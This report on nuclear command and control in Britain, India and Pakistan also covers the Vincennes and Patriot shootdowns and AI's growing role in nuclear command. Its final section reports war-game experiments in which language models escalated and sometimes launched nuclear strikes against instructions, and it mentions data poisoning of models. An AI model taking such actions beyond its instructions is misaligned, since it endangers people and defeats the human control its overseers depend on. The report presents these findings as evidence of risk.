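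The prime minister's order to the submarines goes through the Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer. Charles Guthrie, who held that post in the late 1990s, told BBC radio in 2008 that a chief who thought the prime minister had gone mad would make sure nobody obeyed the order, and that the forces' ultimate loyalty was to the Queen. General Milley never claimed a right to block such an order. British officers swear allegiance to the Crown, but the monarch normally acts on ministers' advice, and no statute gives the chief a veto. Guthrie's safeguard would let a general, perhaps with the monarch's support, overrule the head of an elected government.

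A British prime minister should have more time to decide whether to launch than an American president. Britain has no missile silos to lose, an enemy would struggle to find the submarine on patrol, and the government has said since 1998 that its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. The main danger is that an attack on London would kill everyone who could give the order.

The rules differ for the American nuclear weapons that Britain plans to carry on new F-35A aircraft. A minister told the House of Lords in July 2025 that the weapons would stay under American control, that NATO's nuclear planning group would have to agree to the mission, and that the prime minister would have to authorise the British aircraft (Parallel Parliament, 2025). An American president would therefore need the prime minister's consent to use these aircraft, although no American official can veto a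 strike by the president's own forces.

### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. According to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*, the Chief of the Defence Staff first explains "precisely what damage a Trident missile could cause". The letters go into safes on the submarines, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

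Nobody outside government knows the contents of any letter. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and putting the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia.

A commander may open the letter only if both the prime minister and a designated deputy, usually a senior minister, are dead. The Royal Navy does not publish the procedure, but in outline it works like this:

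1. The submarine stops receiving the navy's regular signals.
2. The crew tries other channels. Rear Admiral John Gower, who used to oversee nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes in *United Kingdom* a system with several communication paths and frequencies and with fall-back equipment, so one broken transmitter should not be enough to cause alarm.
3. The crew looks for other signs that the country still functions. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of them is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.
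4. If all the checks fail, the commander opens the safe and reads the letter.

The prime minister's letter is a form of predelegation, but it leaves more of the decision with a civilian than Eisenhower's instructions did. Eisenhower's commanders judged both whether the conditions existed and how to respond, while a British commander judges only whether the government is gone, unless the letter also leaves the response to the commander. But the prime minister decides without knowing who will attack, why, or how many people will still be alive. The commander might open a letter ordering retaliation when retaliation could no longer protect anybody.

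### Why Trident has no lock

Trident has no coded lock that someone on shore must open. Britain chose not to follow the United States in fitting one, on the grounds that an enemy might destroy the chain of command before it could send the code. The letters depend on this choice, because a crew that needed a code from London could not carry out a letter's instructions after London had been destroyed. The navy could keep the code in the safe with the letter, but then anyone who opened the safe would have the code.

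Professional pride was also a factor. The BBC reported in 2007 that when officials proposed locks in the 1960s, the navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Several crew members must cooperate to launch, which protects against one deranged officer but would not stop a crew that had convinced itself, perhaps after days of silence, that the government was dead. The case of submarine B-59 suggests that this danger is real, although its crew had much poorer communications.

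### What Parliament can ask

Members of Parliament know that the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but they know very little about how. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* says it would use them only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies, and is deliberately ambiguous about the rest. A written question on Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Submarines* asked how a commander on distant patrol would get enough information to judge whether an order to fire was legal. The Ministry of Defence answered that legal advice contributes to the prime minister's decision and that the commander must confirm the order is authentic. It would not say what information the submarine receives. The commander's known duty is therefore to authenticate the order, after the lawyers have given their advice. The prime minister's letters of last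 resort are harder to defend on this point, because no lawyer could have assessed the circumstances in advance.

Parliament has more influence over whether Britain has the weapons at all. The Commons voted in 2007 and 2016 to replace the submarines. But the government did not tell members that a Trident missile had gone off course in a test in June 2016, a few weeks before the second vote. They learned of it from the Sunday Times the following January. The failure might not have changed the result, which was 472 to 117, but members should have been able to consider it before they voted.

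A prime minister is easier to remove than a president. The Commons can bring down a government by a simple majority, and a governing party can replace its leader between elections. But neither could happen fast enough to stop an order the prime minister had already given.

### India's civilian council

India wrote down its rule more fully than Britain did. On 4 January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. Only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's directions. A military Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons.

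The statement did not list the Political Council's members. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that they were the prime minister, the ministers for home affairs, finance, external affairs and defence, and the national security adviser. No serving officer was among them. According to the Indian Defence Review, the heads of the army, navy and air force sit on the Executive Council.

It is less clear whether the prime minister needs the other ministers' agreement. The 1999 draft doctrine, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gave authority to the prime minister personally "or the designated successor(s)". The 2003 statement gave it to a council, but no published rule says how many members must be present or whether they vote. In the Indian Defence Review's view, the prime minister would simply authorise use as the council's head. If so, India's system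 is closer to Britain's than the 2003 statement suggests.

The cabinet's security committee also approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities" without revealing who was in them. Indians therefore cannot tell whether the chains consist of ministers, which would be an ordinary line of succession, or eventually reach generals, which would be predelegation. Ramana and Borja (2019) recount in *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* that the public learned the committee was satisfied with the command arrangements, which amounts to ministers approving their own work. According to the Indian Defence Review, Parliament has not passed a law on the wider National Security Council system.

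### Sealed missiles and submarine patrols

For years India's strongest check on its officers was that they did not hold complete weapons. Civilian atomic scientists kept the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation kept the other warhead parts, and the armed services kept the aircraft and missiles. All three had to cooperate to fire a weapon. The arrangement resembled the American one of the late 1940s, but India could keep it for longer because of its nuclear doctrine. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except possibly in response to a major biological or chemical attack, and to retaliate massively if an enemy uses them. A state that plans only to retaliate can take hours or days to assemble its weapons, provided they survive the attack.

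Newer missiles make this separation harder to keep. The Agni-V, which can reach most of China, travels in and launches from a sealed protective canister, so crews can move it by road and fire it quickly. Opening the canister to add a warhead would lose much of that advantage, so it makes more sense to install the warhead before sealing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged in 2025 that canister missiles might allow India to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime, but this is an inference from the design. Test flights do not show that stored missiles carry live warheads, and the Indian government has not said whether they do.

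Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in 2018 that the submarine INS Arihant had completed India's first deterrent patrol. A submarine that hides at sea to retaliate after a first strike has to carry complete weapons, because nobody can bring it the nuclear cores later. India must either send the crew a code before it can fire, which might not arrive after an attack, or trust the crew with everything it needs to fire. Britain chose to trust the crew, and India has not disclosed its choice.

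The Political Council's legal authority is the same as in 2003, but the physical barrier behind it has weakened, much as happened in the United States when the military took over the bombs in the 1950s.

### Pakistan's army and the Strategic Plans Division

Pakistan's prime minister also chairs its nuclear command authority, but the army built that institution. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Khan (2019), a retired Pakistani brigadier, finds that civilians fully controlled the nuclear programme only briefly in the 1970s, under Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, whom the army overthrew in 1977. When a civilian president resigned in July 1993, he handed authority over nuclear matters to the army chief. Two elected prime ministers alternated in office between 1988 and 1998 but had only nominal control over nuclear policy.

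General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power the year before, announced the National Command Authority in February 2000. A law passed under a civilian government in 2010 made it permanent, with the prime minister as chairman. According to Khan, it had five civilian members (the prime minister and the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior) and four military chiefs. One of its committees directs the deployment and use of nuclear weapons, and another oversees their development.

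The secretariat of Pakistan's National Command Authority is the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which has more than a hundred officers under an army general. It drafts nuclear policy, prepares the war plans, stores the warheads, controls their movement, manages the budget and directs civilian nuclear work in energy and medicine. Ministers choose among options written by the SPD, using information it supplies. The authority's chairman may delegate powers to the SPD's military head. Nawaz Sharif's party promised before the 2013 election to reform the system but did not do so in its five years in office. Parliament tends to avoid the subject as too sensitive.

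A good argument for the SPD is that one powerful organisation is easier to hold responsible than several competing ones, at least for someone with the authority to question it. Before the SPD gained full control, lax oversight allowed the scientist A. Q. Khan to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In peacetime the SPD keeps warheads in secure storage, separate from the missiles and aircraft. Khan thinks the warheads probably have codes that the SPD would release once the National Command Authority had approved their use. War would severely strain this arrangement. In 2011 Pakistan introduced the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres, to deter a sudden Indian armoured attack. To be useful, it has to be near the front, where Indian forces might destroy it or cut it off.

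Khan describes three choices in a crisis. Commanders could leave the weapons in storage, which is safest but weakens deterrence. They could disperse the warheads and missiles separately and join them on orders, which he considers highly unlikely because a surprise attack might catch them unready. Or they could disperse complete weapons and give field units instructions for what to do if communications fail. Pakistani officials insist that control would remain central throughout, but Khan expects Pakistan to lean towards this last choice, which he calls partial predelegation. If Indian forces were advancing, he thinks Pakistan would probably put being able to use the weapons ahead of preventing accidental or unauthorised use.

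### What changed in November 2025

Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, published in The Gazette of Pakistan, made the army chief the head of all the country's armed forces, with the additional title of Chief of the Defense Forces. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, to whom the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) had answered, and created a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander, who must come from the army, on the army chief's recommendation.

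A companion law, the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), gives the commander a three-year term, makes renewal depend on the army chief's recommendation, and bars courts from reviewing the appointment. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed the first commander, General Aamer Raza, in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026).

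The new command combines the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force, which previously had separate commands that the SPD coordinated. According to a November 2025 article in South Asian Voices, a site supported by the Stimson Center in Washington, the commander reports directly to the army chief. The article argues that a single chain will speed up decisions and reduce the risk that confusion between services leads to escalation, especially now that Pakistan has a separate force for conventional long-range missiles. These are real benefits. India would find it hard to tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one in flight, and a single headquarters should at least know what both forces are doing. But the navy and air force lose influence, and an officer in either service now has fewer independent superiors to appeal to if an order seems wrong.

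Parliament completed the change on 20 August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaced the chairman, whose post had been abolished, with the army chief throughout the 2010 law and gave the new commander a seat on the authority. Civilians still outnumber officers five to four, but two of the officers are now the army chief and a general appointed on the chief's recommendation.

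Opposition members complained that they had not received copies of the bills and asked for two or three days to read them. The law minister told them to "learn to make use of technology", because the text was on their tablets, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). The opposition members walked out, and the Senate passed both bills the same day, according to News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026).

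### Geography, fear and trust

Feaver explained the choice between assertive and delegative control mainly by how quickly a state must use its weapons or lose them and how far its politicians trust its officers. Vipin Narang, in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), added the state's alliances and neighbours. A state that has no dependable protector and faces a stronger army across a land border tends to threaten early nuclear use, which requires weapons near the front and some delegation to the people holding them. A state that does not face such a threat can rely on retaliation, and its politicians can keep the weapons under tight control if they distrust the military.

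India and Pakistan fit Narang's account well. India is large, and the Himalayas make a Chinese invasion difficult, so Indian politicians could keep the warheads away from the army at little risk. Pakistan is more vulnerable because it is long and narrow, with major cities near the Indian border and a smaller army than India's. Britain fits Feaver's account. A few warheads could destroy its government, and its politicians have little reason to fear a naval coup, so they give submarine crews the means to fire.

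| | Britain | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise use | Prime minister | Political Council under the prime minister | National Command Authority under the prime minister |
| Officers on the deciding body | None | None | Four of nine members |
| Who holds the weapons | Submarine crews | Scientists and the services, with a shift towards the services | The SPD; field units in a crisis |
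| Coded lock | None controlled from shore | Not disclosed | Probable, with codes at the SPD |
| If the leaders are dead | Letter in the submarine's safe | Undisclosed alternate chains | Undisclosed contingency plans |

Pakistan is hard to fit into Feaver's theory because the two pressures conflict. Short distances favour delegation, while a history of coups gives politicians strong reason to hold the codes themselves, which they have never been powerful enough to do. The SPD's tight control of field units looks like assertive control, but officers exercise it, so Pakistan has much more central control than civilian control.

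Narang's account also explains India's past better than its current direction. Indian politicians do not seem to trust the army more than they did in 2003. Chinese and Pakistani missiles, and Indian engineers' new ability to build missile canisters and submarines, have done more to change the arsenal than any growth in trust.

### Does a civilian chair control the weapons?

A prime minister who chairs a nuclear council controls the weapons only if he or she would learn of officers' plans in time to refuse, and the officers would obey. The Kargil war of 1999, fought before Pakistan had its National Command Authority, provides some evidence on whether a prime minister would learn in time. Bruce Riedel, a White House official who attended the talks that ended the war, wrote that President Clinton asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that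 Sharif seemed taken aback. Pakistani officers have denied this, and Sharif may have been feigning surprise, but American officials evidently found it plausible that a prime minister would not know.

Pakistani law supports civilian control more strongly than critics sometimes acknowledge. The amendment kept the clause in *The Constitution of Pakistan* that gives the federal government "control and command" of the armed forces. Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), the army chief has operational command but is responsible to that government. A nuclear strike without the National Command Authority's approval would be illegal.

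The legal case for civilian control in Pakistan is weaker when it comes to dismissing a field marshal, the rank held by the current army chief, Asim Munir. The 27th constitutional amendment allows a field marshal to be removed only by the procedure for impeaching a president, and gives him the same lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution as the president. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) points out that removing him takes two-thirds of parliament, while a simple majority can remove the prime minister. Removing the field marshal therefore requires the votes of 288 of the 432 members of both houses, while removing the prime minister, who is supposed to oversee him, requires 169 of the 336 members of the National Assembly.

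British and Indian prime ministers can replace a senior officer who resists them, so their authority is more than formal, even though a British submarine crew could physically fire without the prime minister's approval. A Pakistani prime minister could legally refuse to approve a strike, but officers whose careers depend on the army chief would hold the codes.

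## Automated air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

A president facing a nuclear attack may have minutes to decide, but the crew of a warship or missile battery may have only seconds. Armed forces therefore use software for much of the work of air defence. It tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and, in some modes, fires unless a person stops it. Two of the best-documented failures happened in opposite ways. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes acted against correct data on their consoles, while in 2003 American Patriot crews trusted computers that had misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles.

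### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The cruiser USS Vincennes had an Aegis combat system, which linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. In July 1988 it was protecting ships in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the morning of 3 July from the ship's data tapes and its crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

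Iranian gunboats had fired at a helicopter from the Vincennes. The ship and a frigate went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT, and the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 06:47 Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, so the airline timetable that one operator checked was little help.

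| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) and altitude of the airliner | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for anything leaving Iran |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Send the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports an Iranian F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
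| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hits |

All 290 people on board died.

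The F-14 report came from a misread signal from a transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft when a ship or ground station queries it. The airliner's transponder sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But an operator left his query equipment aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the weather carried signals unusually far. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, replying with a code that Iranian F-14s used. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

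The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the tapes show the airliner climbing all the way. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment": the operator who made the reports was so sure an F-14 was attacking that his mind rejected figures that did not fit. Fogarty thought the operator might also have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, but small readouts at individual consoles did. Rogers relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on the operator. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

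Only Rogers and one other officer had authority to release the ship's weapons. Under the rules of engagement, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Rogers could have fired without asking anyone if there was no time. He did ask the task force commander in Bahrain, who agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander's data link was not working, so he based his approval only on what the Vincennes had told him by radio.

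One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. About 18 miles away, on the frigate USS Sides, a sailor identified the aircraft as a pilgrim flight. A shipmate recalled that they told a senior officer, but the officer did not remember it. The captain of the Sides noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another aircraft. Nobody seems to have passed these assessments from the Sides to Rogers, although he had just taken command of that ship too.

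Rogers had known about the possible threat for three minutes and forty seconds, and was fighting the gunboats throughout. He had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark, but his defences would become less effective once it came within ten miles. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that this left Rogers less than a minute to decide.

### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

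The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its crew can order each shot or put it in an automatic mode, in which it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found that the operating procedure had been "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

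Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw its symbol coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. This killed two airmen, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

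The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder did not answer Patriot's encrypted query, probably because its power supply had failed without alerting the aircrew. The battery had no codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

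In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot was the third airman to die. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

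The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, many of even a very accurate classifier's alarms would be false. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In fact the batteries engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. The board thought that automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq never launched one.

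### A veto without the means to use it

An operator who can stop a shot also needs a reason to think the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that killed Main and Williams had almost no such reason, since the symbol on their screen and the unanswered transponder query both indicated an enemy missile. Automation bias is at most a partial explanation, because the crew had very little contrary evidence to neglect.

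The Patriot crew also had little practice at doubting the system. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and engage early. Waiting was also frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. A system with an operator on the loop fires unless the operator stops it, so hesitating has the same effect as approving the shot.

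*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), published by Drone Wars UK, examined this problem across 28 air defence systems. By Bode's account, it found that decades of automation had gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force, and argued that this sets a bad precedent. If governments accept a brief, poorly informed approval as human control in air defence, they may accept it for newer autonomous weapons too. The report cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, so the precedent could spread widely.

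Their argument is persuasive about how human control fails but less informative about how often, because disasters lead to inquiries, while an operator who stops a mistaken shot may leave no public record. The Vincennes also complicates the argument, because its crew had enough information to avoid the mistake. Rogers needed someone to check what people were saying against the altitude on a console, but everyone who could have done so was busy or already convinced.

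### Who answered for the deaths

President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty, who then investigated it, worked on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. He found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy.

His superiors disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and criticised the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle and ignore repeated warnings.

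The warnings were weaker than Crowe suggested. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military emergency channel, although the US Department of Defense investigation includes a Navy briefing that told ships commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The other four used the international emergency channel. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to it, and he found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

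Crist had issued one administrative censure, but the US Department of Defense told him to withdraw it. The published memorandum does not name the recipient, who was probably Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, the air-defence adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

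Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, so the court never ruled on whether Rogers had acted lawfully. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who had died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, but it did not admit legal liability.

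The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so it too left no obvious candidate for punishment. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry took 12 months, partly because Britain had difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. British ministers therefore depended on an ally's records when they had to answer to Parliament for two deaths caused by that ally's weapon.

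The inquiries did more to change equipment and training than to hold individuals responsible. Fogarty recommended letting the large Aegis screens show altitude, keeping the transponder equipment aimed at the aircraft an operator had selected, and using drones that flew like airliners in missile exercises. The British inquiry's reviewer wanted cockpit warnings for every kind of transponder failure and a check with controllers after each take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over firing, which would require new software, displays and training. It was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted transponder system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

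### When waiting loses the ship

Rogers had good reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit another American warship in the Gulf, USS Stark, with two missiles. The Stark did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain, who retired, and the United States revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait to be fired on before firing. A captain comparing the two cases might reasonably have concluded that firing was safer for his career than waiting.

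The speed of missiles is a stronger argument for automation. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, describes Phalanx, a gun on British ships that can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once someone switches it to automatic. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds, too little time for anyone to usefully review each shot. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that in some cases, including ship self-defence, a system works less well with a person in the loop.

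Patriot's record against missiles also supports this argument, since none of the nine it engaged caused damage or casualties. Even the Vincennes case provides some support, because Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis, which showed a climbing aircraft with no F-14 code.

Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and standing orders told the crew to treat everything leaving Iran as a possible enemy. Software that followed the same orders might have fired at 20 miles, when Rogers did not.

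Automation is easiest to justify when few harmless objects could be mistaken for the target. Few things other than missiles fly towards a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound, whereas airliners and returning fighters share the sky with enemy aircraft. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic for an hour in a dangerous strait still makes a decision that an inquiry can examine. This resembles predelegation, except that the captain delegates to a machine instead of a commander. The authority should be as narrow as the threat allows, with limits on the area, the time and the kinds of target.

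### Who would release a Golden Dome interceptor

Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building, would extend these questions to the defence of the whole country. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in April that the shield would have layers on Earth and in space, and would protect against accidental and unauthorised launches as well as deliberate attacks on the leadership.

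The space-based layer has the least time to act. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor meant to hit the missile during the burn must leave its orbit well before the burn ends. If assessing a launch and reaching the president took five minutes, as assumed above for a nuclear attack, the president could not approve the shot in time. A mistaken shot would kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear strike, but it could destroy a rocket carrying astronauts or a satellite, possibly over Russia or China during a crisis.

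Current and former officials have disagreed about the human role or been vague about it. In August 2025 Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said that Golden Dome must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). That month Defense One (2025) reported that officials had given no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice. Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told the outlet that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and supervise the firing.

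In 2026 officials talked mostly about helping people decide faster. Holmes, a Golden Dome official, said that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers" (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026). This suggests that a person would still choose, but Holmes also expected that more autonomy would mean fewer people were needed to run the weapons. In August Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the first large tests had checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In September military leaders again described a key role for AI in command and control (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*).

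None of these statements identifies who would authorise an interception, or who could switch the system to fire on its own. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that military space software already follows rules people wrote months earlier and acts in milliseconds, before anyone accountable can reconstruct its decisions. If Golden Dome works the same way, whoever writes its firing rules will in effect decide when it fires. Congress could ask to see those rules while the system is still in testing.

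## AI in nuclear command and the promise that humans decide

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have said in some form that humans will keep control of their nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. Most of these promises concern the order to fire, but militaries are adopting AI first for the work that precedes it, such as reading sensor data and preparing options.

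### How far AI has got

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Six months earlier, however, General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, had told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of NC3 modernisation, quotes Cotton as also seeing opportunities to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture", under human authority.

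The Pentagon is also trying to connect the sensors and headquarters of all its services in one network, with AI to organise the incoming data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that one of the project's five lines of effort is to add nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to the network. By September 2026, AI was already being used for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

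AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical, arguing that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. This is probably right about the launch order itself, but a leader who would never let software give that order may still be willing to let it summarise the radar data.

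### How an error could reach a president

Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sort the uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into strategic warning, targeting and decision support, which includes communications (*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds planning and predictive maintenance, which it describes as more promising. The errors in the table are hypothetical, and in each one a human still gives the order.

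| Work | What AI could do | How an error could affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment | It mistakes a test launch for an attack and reports high confidence |
| Message routing | Rank reports and forward them between headquarters | It marks an officer's doubts as routine, and they arrive too late |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and estimate the damage | It underestimates civilian deaths, and lawyers approve a strike they would have rejected |
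| Option generation | Propose responses during a crisis | It omits a smaller strike, or the option of waiting |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | It reports sound submarine missiles as faulty, and the president fears losing the silos |

A planning error could remain in the president's black book for years before anyone needed the option, leaving time to find it, but a warning error would appear when there was almost no time to check anything.

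Combining data from separate sensors can also weaken the safeguard they provide. Suppose satellites and radars each have a one in a hundred chance of wrongly confirming an attack during an unusual event. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one such event in 10,000. Now suppose one model interprets both sets of data and has a one in a thousand chance of a fault that corrupts both readings. The chance of a double false confirmation rises to about 11 in 10,000, but the president would still hear that two kinds of sensor agreed.

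Shanahan warns that errors could also spread from model to model. An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It also warns that if nuclear and conventional forces share a network, a cyberattack on the conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

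There have been so few nuclear crises that engineers have little real data with which to train a model for one. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of general text, are a possible alternative. But in one experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, five such models played national leaders in a simulated world, and all five escalated to some extent. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later experiment with 12 models, better reasoning did not remove the danger, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against instructions.

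Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments, and playing a president in a game differs greatly from helping a real one. The results are therefore weak evidence about what current models would do in a command centre. They give stronger support to Shanahan's modest proposal that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### What governments have promised

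Britain said in June 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI. That August the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for an NPT conference to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch to the warnings and advice that precede it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these and later statements.

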